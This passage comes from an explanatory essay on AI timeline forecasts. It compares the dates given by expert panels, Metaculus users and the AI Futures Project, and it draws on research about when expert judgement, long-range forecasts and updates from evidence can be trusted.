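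Panelists' expectations of AI have risen slightly. The institute asked them twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one point of their earlier answer. The ninth wave, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy.

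### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Anyone can make a forecast on Metaculus, and about 1,900 people have answered its main question on general AI. In the second half of 2026, their median date was 8 November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. This median is about twenty years earlier than the LEAP experts' date.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as general AI. The Metaculus rules, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* repeats, require a single system that can pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, pictures and sound, answer examination questions in many fields, write computer programs and direct a robot in assembling a model car. A system could do all of this and still be worse than a good accountant at accountancy, so Metaculus could declare general AI years before most of the LEAP panel did.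 The forecasters also differ, because Metaculus users choose their questions, and those who spend their free time forecasting AI are likely to be impressed by it.

The Metaculus date combines the two events that Turing kept apart, because the criteria include a Turing test. A machine that could redesign itself but could not pass as human in conversation would not qualify. A companion question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, also requires a Turing test, of the kind that would win the silver award in the Loebner Prize. The system must also solve Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn an old video game. In December 2024 the median forecast for this question was December 2026. By the second half of 2026 it was September 2027. The forecast moved nine months later while language models were improving very fast,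 which would make sense if forecasters doubt that anyone will hold the required Turing test.

The forecast date for the stronger system has moved back and forth. In February 2025 it was April 2030, according to a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In October 2025, when 1,800 forecasters had answered Barnett's question, it was October 2033. It then returned to late 2030. These reversals are reassuring in one respect, because if a group's date moved in the same direction every year, its members could predict their next revision and should make it now.

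Metaculus forecasters also estimated how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI, with a median of 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the site's median date for the first general AI. Adding medians is imprecise, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, but the three numbers are still hard to reconcile. These forecasters also don't expect the world to change beyond recognition immediately. The 35 who answered a question about world economic growth five years after AGI gave a median of 7.4% a year, which is very high by historical standards but about half of what MacAskill needs to win his bet.

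The earliest dates from any established group come from the AI Futures Project, a small research organisation that wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of runaway AI progress. The group forecasts when several milestones will be reached. One is a "superhuman AI researcher", which is good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Another is "top-expert-dominating AI", which goes beyond human-level AI because it is better than the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

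In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Each also gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, a condition the AI Futures Project made explicit in August after finding that its members had been making different assumptions. Anyone who thinks companies or governments may slow it would therefore expect later dates, even if the model is right about the technology.

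The AI Futures Project has revised its dates quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. The main reason for the November change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%.

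Forecasters should change their model when results surprise them, and these forecasters did so openly. But METR would not be surprised if the true pace of progress at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, so much of the November forecast depends on one uncertain measurement at one company.

| Forecasters | When | What they forecast | Year of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
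| Machine learning researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Machine learning researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2050 if it happens before 2100, about 2058 overall |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047 if it happens before 2100 |
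| Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test and three other tests | 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | Around the end of 2027, if nobody slows down |

Differences in definition explain only part of this spread. LEAP's date is later, even though its definition should be easier to meet, because it leaves out physical work, which the 2023 question about tasks included, and allows the machine to cost more than a person. The LEAP panel also answered after nearly three more years of rapid progress. The date clearly also depends on who answers and on the requirement that most of a panel of economists, policy researchers and engineers agree.

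### Which way the short-range errors ran

Groups of experts have also underestimated AI progress, though by less than Hut, an outsider who guessed a hundred years for Go. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts by AI researchers, superforecasters, company leaders and Todd himself with the following 18 months of progress. Todd writes about AI forecasting and is also a member of the LEAP panel.

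| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major unsolved mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
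| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 (LEAP) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most LEAP forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own two forecasts in the table were more optimistic than most of the panel's, so the others missed by more.

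The largest error concerned mathematics. The fourth AI Impacts survey asked more than 1,000 researchers for forecasts, and their median date for AI to solve a problem in the class of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set with a $1 million prize for each, was almost thirty years away. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

The LEAP panel did better on a similar question, whether AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve it. In 2025, its median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts were at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. An event that happens early doesn't refute a 60% forecast. But if the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 means about 6% a year and 81% means about 10%, so even the optimistic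 quarter would have been surprised to see it within roughly a year.

This record looks more one-sided than it is because a forecast of a score for the end of 2026 can be proved too slow as soon as the score passes it, but can't be proved too fast until the year ends. Sceptics have the opposite advantage with dates for human-level AI, where only the early dates can have failed so far. The 2022 tournament avoids this problem because its questions about test scores had a fixed date that has passed, and its errors were also toward forecasting progress that was too slow.

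People also remember the tests that AI passed. Forecasts about slower changes have done well. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

Errors in the opposite direction come mostly from people who work in AI companies or write scenarios. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes sixteen months. Of five bold public predictions that AI Forecast Ledger has settled, only the one about an olympiad medal came true. The other four, including one that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, were for too much too soon. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expect in six months takes between six and eighteen.

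Groups asked for forecasts have tended to underestimate the pace of progress, while enthusiasts who volunteered forecasts have tended to overestimate it. Actual test scores have usually been closer to the enthusiasts' forecasts, and actual economic outcomes closer to the groups'.

### From two years to thirty

Errors in short-range forecasts are an uncertain guide to correcting the long-range dates. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% in thirteen months, at least four times as fast. If the LEAP experts' wait for AGI is too long by the same factor, their 24 years become six and 2050 becomes 2032. But the same panel was about right on growth and jobs, and correcting by that record would leave 2050 unchanged. Nobody knows which record the AGI forecast will resemble. Outperforming professionals in every office job takes skills that show up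 in test scores, but it also involves vague instructions, long projects and trust, where progress has been harder to measure.

A single release can also distort a comparison over a short period. When the eighth LEAP wave opened, the best AI model could complete 90-minute tasks 80% of the time. Panelists expected that task length to double by December. It doubled within three weeks, when METR published its result for Anthropic's Mythos model, which already existed. The panelists had misjudged the date by seven months. Over thirty years, errors like that would mostly average out, but the error from a mistaken assumption about whether progress will keep accelerating would grow.

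Good calibration in general doesn't guarantee much about forecasts of human-level AI either. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts, made hours to years ahead, generally matched how often events occurred, though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Researchers can measure calibration on such questions because there are so many of them, and high and low guesses cancel out. Human-level AI will arrive only once, if at all, and forecasts of it could all err in the same direction, as did those that expected slower progress on the olympiad.

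The earliest date given a probability in the long-range surveys is 2027. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by then. If that doesn't happen, it won't be evidence against the survey, because events with a 10% chance usually don't happen. The median forecast can't be checked until 2047.

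## How much weight should an expert's date carry?

Nobody can check the surveys' long-range dates yet, so we have to judge them indirectly, by asking whether predicting when human-level AI will arrive is the kind of task people get good at. Psychologists who study expert judgement have found that its quality depends mainly on the task and much less on the expert.

### When experts earn their confidence

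In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) sorted professions by how well their experienced members perform. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and poor at others.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), tried to explain such differences. Gary Klein had studied people with remarkable skill, and he cites nurses who could tell that a newborn baby was developing an infection before blood tests showed it. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors, starting with his own. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could foresee how each would do, but results from the training school showed that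 his assessments were practically worthless. The two expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires a situation with reliable signs of what is coming and a person who has learned those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

They also adopted a definition of intuition from Herbert Simon, who had predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. Simon called intuition "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". By that definition, nobody can have a skilled intuition about how close human-level AI is, because nobody has ever seen a field reach it.

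Shanteau listed conditions that favour good expert judgement, and Armstrong and colleagues checked predicted AI dates against them. The only condition these predictions clearly meet is that people expect some errors. The table compares predicting a date for human-level AI with answering a much narrower question.

| Favourable condition | Date of human-level AI | A model's score on a named test next year |
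|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | None until it happens | Within a year |
| Repeated cases | One event | Many tests, every year |
| Experts agree on what they are judging | They disagree about what would count | The test has a scoring rule |
| The problem breaks into parts | Only if someone knows the parts | Past scores, computing power and spending |
| Aids to calculation | Models that rest on disputed assumptions | Trend lines |
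| Some errors expected | Yes | Yes |

Breaking a problem into parts can improve a forecast, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate one. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop proposed that ten people spend two months on making machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the proposal divided the work sensibly and that the organisers had real experience, including Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed an early IBM computer. Hubert Dreyfus had no background in AI but was more accurate about the next few decades, so comparing credentials would have been misleading.

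Kahneman and Klein's idea of "fractionated expertise" helps explain this. Experts get feedback on one task and carry their confidence over to another that looks similar. Weather forecasters, for instance, are better at predicting rain than hail. The Dartmouth group had learned what computers could do with mathematics and logic before anyone knew how much harder ordinary language would be.

Researchers today can misjudge AI even in their own daily work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful they are now. But it shows that using a technology every day doesn't make clear whether it saves time unless someone times the work.

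### Hard work and new ideas

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish grind from insight. People can predict fairly well when they will reach a goal that needs only more of a known kind of effort, but some goals need an idea that nobody has had. Their example was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unsolved. They argue that if building human-level AI is as hard as that, any predicted date for it needs a much wider margin of error.

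Kurzweil treats AI largely as grind when he sets his dates, while Aaronson treated it as a long series of insights when he wrote of "many more centuries". For language models, grind has mattered more than most sceptics expected, because the models kept improving as developers made them larger. A forecaster in 2026 therefore has several years of measured progress from a method that is still improving, which Simon and Minsky lacked, and that is a good reason to give a current date more weight than one from 1965. Predicting human-level AI from test scores still requires judgement. We can calculate when computers will reach some level of power, but an expert has to judge whether that level is enough, and no one has had the feedback needed to learn to make that judgement.

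### Narrower questions

Experts do better on questions in the right-hand column of the table. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. The least accurate forecast, for a test of hacking skills called Cybench, was 20 percentage points too low. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that forecasters underestimated revenue growth in 2025 and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

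These questions looked only a year ahead. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament did badly on similar questions about test scores three years away, so a precise question is not enough to make forecasts accurate if the horizon is long.

Accuracy on short-range questions also doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on 38 settled questions and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. Individual participants did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends, though the median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. For questions a few years away, it makes sense to start from a trend line and a group median, and to ask any expert who departs from them to explain why.

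### Twenty-five-year forecasts in politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock is one of the few researchers who have scored forecasts over decades, the span that most AI dates cover. His earlier book on political experts, published in 2005, contained hardly any results beyond five years. Despite its reputation, it also didn't show that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Kahneman and Klein relied on this book when they called long-term political forecasting "simply impossible".

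*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports on longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated people from other fields how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

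The team scored each forecast by (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. Events that specialists gave more than a 50% chance failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, the specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage.

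This only just refutes the claim that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead. The 1988 group had 13 members and the 1997 group had 34. They spent about a minute on each country, and the scale had steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

Nuclear proliferation was easier to forecast than AI in one important respect, because several countries had already built a bomb, so specialists knew the steps and could see who was taking them. A closer comparison is another question from 1997, about the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. The specialists gave this an average chance of 11% within 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had occurred in the first ten years,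 they would have scored worse. Human-level AI is also a single event that may or may not happen, so the more dismissive group can seem right for decades and then suddenly be proved wrong.

### Correcting for interest

Company leaders find it easier to attract investors and staff if people believe that human-level AI is near. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts the leaders' dates of 2026 to 2029 with the much slower progress that the median member of the LEAP panel expects. It is reasonable to discount the leaders' dates somewhat, but nearly everyone who knows the subject well has a stake in the answer. People who work on the dangers of AI matter more if human-level AI is coming soon, and scholars who have built a reputation on the limits of machines, or on a rival method, lose something if it is.

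An expert's motive to slant a forecast is a reason to check it, but doesn't prove bias. Tetlock and colleagues expected specialists in nuclear proliferation to exaggerate the danger, because that would make their field look important. Forecasters overestimated proliferation on average, but the specialists did so the least.

It is also easy to discount an expert's date too much. Suppose a chief executive predicts human-level AI by 2028, and we decide that he would say so whatever he knew. His prediction is then not evidence either way, so we should return to the date we believed before he spoke, not move it later. Any measurements he offers that outsiders can repeat deserve attention whatever his motives.

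A forecast can affect whether it comes true. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, a prediction that AI is near can raise billions for chips and bring AI nearer, while a prediction of disaster can lead governments to slow AI development. In either case, the outcome will be a poor test of how well the forecaster understood the technology.

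### Who speaks, and about what

People who volunteer a date tend to expect AI earlier than similar people who give one only when asked. Sceptics are self-selected too. Someone who thinks the question is silly is unlikely to answer a survey about it, while someone who believes he can prove AI impossible may write a book. Later readers favour Simon's mistakes and Dreyfus's successes because they make better stories than Simon's successes and Dreyfus's mistakes. Armstrong and colleagues warn that people also edit their own memories to believe they were right all along, so the only safe record is what someone wrote at the time. Asking the same people again, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with its LEAP panel, at least prevents a change in who is answering from changing the answer.

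Vague wording makes claims on both sides hard to test. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Jürgen Schmidhuber's prediction of an "Omega point" around 2040 also leaves readers to work out what would count as one. On the sceptical side, the philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that machines cannot match minds, because a formal system cannot prove a certain true statement about itself. His argument doesn't rule out any behaviour we could observe in a machine.

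Armstrong and colleagues recommend rewriting such claims so that an observer could check them. They extract from Lucas the prediction that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference. This is more likely to be true than his original conclusion but rules out far less, as usually happens when a vague claim is made precise. Lucas might not accept the new version, but a forecaster who rejects every testable version of a claim has not told us what to expect.

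Forecasters can also change a milestone after the result is known. Sceptics did this when they decided that chess had never required intelligence. Optimists do it when they count a missed prediction as a hit, as Kurzweil did with computers in clothing. Changing one's mind about a test is sometimes right, because people learn from seeing how a machine passed it. It is fair to check whether anyone raised the objection before the result. People who still ask for two hours of questioning in 2026 are keeping to a condition that Kapor set in 2002. But someone who said in 2019 that machines would never converse fluently has changed the test if they now say that fluency was never the point.

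Tetlock and colleagues found similar habits in the dispute over long-range forecasting itself. People demand stronger evidence for results they dislike than for results they like. The team proposes that opponents agree in advance on which results would change their minds, and by how much. The bets between Kurzweil and Kapor and between MacAskill and Moll are simple versions of this.

### "They have always been wrong"

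Many people skip all these corrections and argue that experts have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s and have always been wrong, so they are wrong now.

The history does justify trusting the forecasters less. But a forecast is evidence about a date only if the forecaster would have been less likely to make it had the true date been different. If researchers say "twenty years" whatever the state of their field, their forecast is no more evidence for a long wait than for a short one.

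The time that has passed without human-level AI does count against an early date. Seventy years of failure make a long wait somewhat more likely, and would do so even if nobody had ever made a forecast. Treating the failed predictions as further evidence, however many there were, counts the same seventy years twice.

The shortcut would also discredit the sceptics, who were wrong about Go and about what digital computers could do. Yet their mistakes don't show that human-level AI is about to arrive. Aaronson came to accept that people who expect no dramatic change have to defend their probabilities too. We also can't correct every forecast by assuming that experts are too cautious about technology. Participants in the same tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green energy. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram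 in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

### An illustrative calculation

The following calculation shows how to work out how much a success should change the view of someone who doubted the optimists. Its starting beliefs are invented, so only the method applies to real ones.

Imagine two views held in the year 2000 about when software would pass a short test. Both assume the same chance of success every year, but one has a median wait of 29 years and the other a median wait of 300. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of at least one success in T years is

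1 − (1 − p)^T

With a median wait of m years, the chance of a pass within T years is 1 − 2^(−T/m). Over the 26 years to 2026, that chance is 46% under the first view and 6% under the second. Software did pass, which was about eight times as likely under the first view as under the second. Someone who began with 20% confidence in the first view and 80% in the second had odds of 1 to 4 for the first view. Multiplying by eight gives odds of 8 to 4, or 67% confidence in the first view.

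| Confidence in the 29-year view in 2000 | After a pass by 2026 | If nothing had passed by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 3% |
| 20% | 67% | 12% |
| 50% | 89% | 36% |

The last column is relevant to the argument from past failure. Twenty-six years without a pass would have lowered 20% confidence in the first view only to 12%, because failure over that period was more likely than not even under that view. A success is much stronger evidence here, because it was so unlikely under the second view.

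This calculation leaves out a good deal, including other views and the year of the pass. If 40% of the initial confidence had gone to a median wait of 100 years and 40% to 300, confidence in the 29-year view would rise from 20% to only 51%. If we count the 24 years without a pass as well as the success in 2025, the evidence counts somewhat less against the 300-year view. The ratio falls from eight to about six, and the result from 67% to 60%.

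The choice of test matters more. A wait of 29 years from 2000 resembles Kurzweil's forecast, but his was for a long test, and he would have expected machines to pass a short one sooner. Turing's forecasts of 1950 and 1952 allowed about fifty years for the short test and at least a hundred for a much harder one. For someone who held both opinions, a pass on the short test in 2025 would not be evidence against the second forecast. We can't use the last column for the long test either, because nobody has held one, so machines haven't failed it.

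The calculation also leaves out everything after conversation, so the 67% is not the probability of human-level AI by 2029 or of a Singularity by 2045. To apply any of the update to those events, a forecaster must first say how closely they are linked to passing a short test. Someone who believed in 2000 that only a machine with full human intelligence could pass one would have linked the events to the test very closely, and now has to accept either that such a machine exists or that the belief was wrong.
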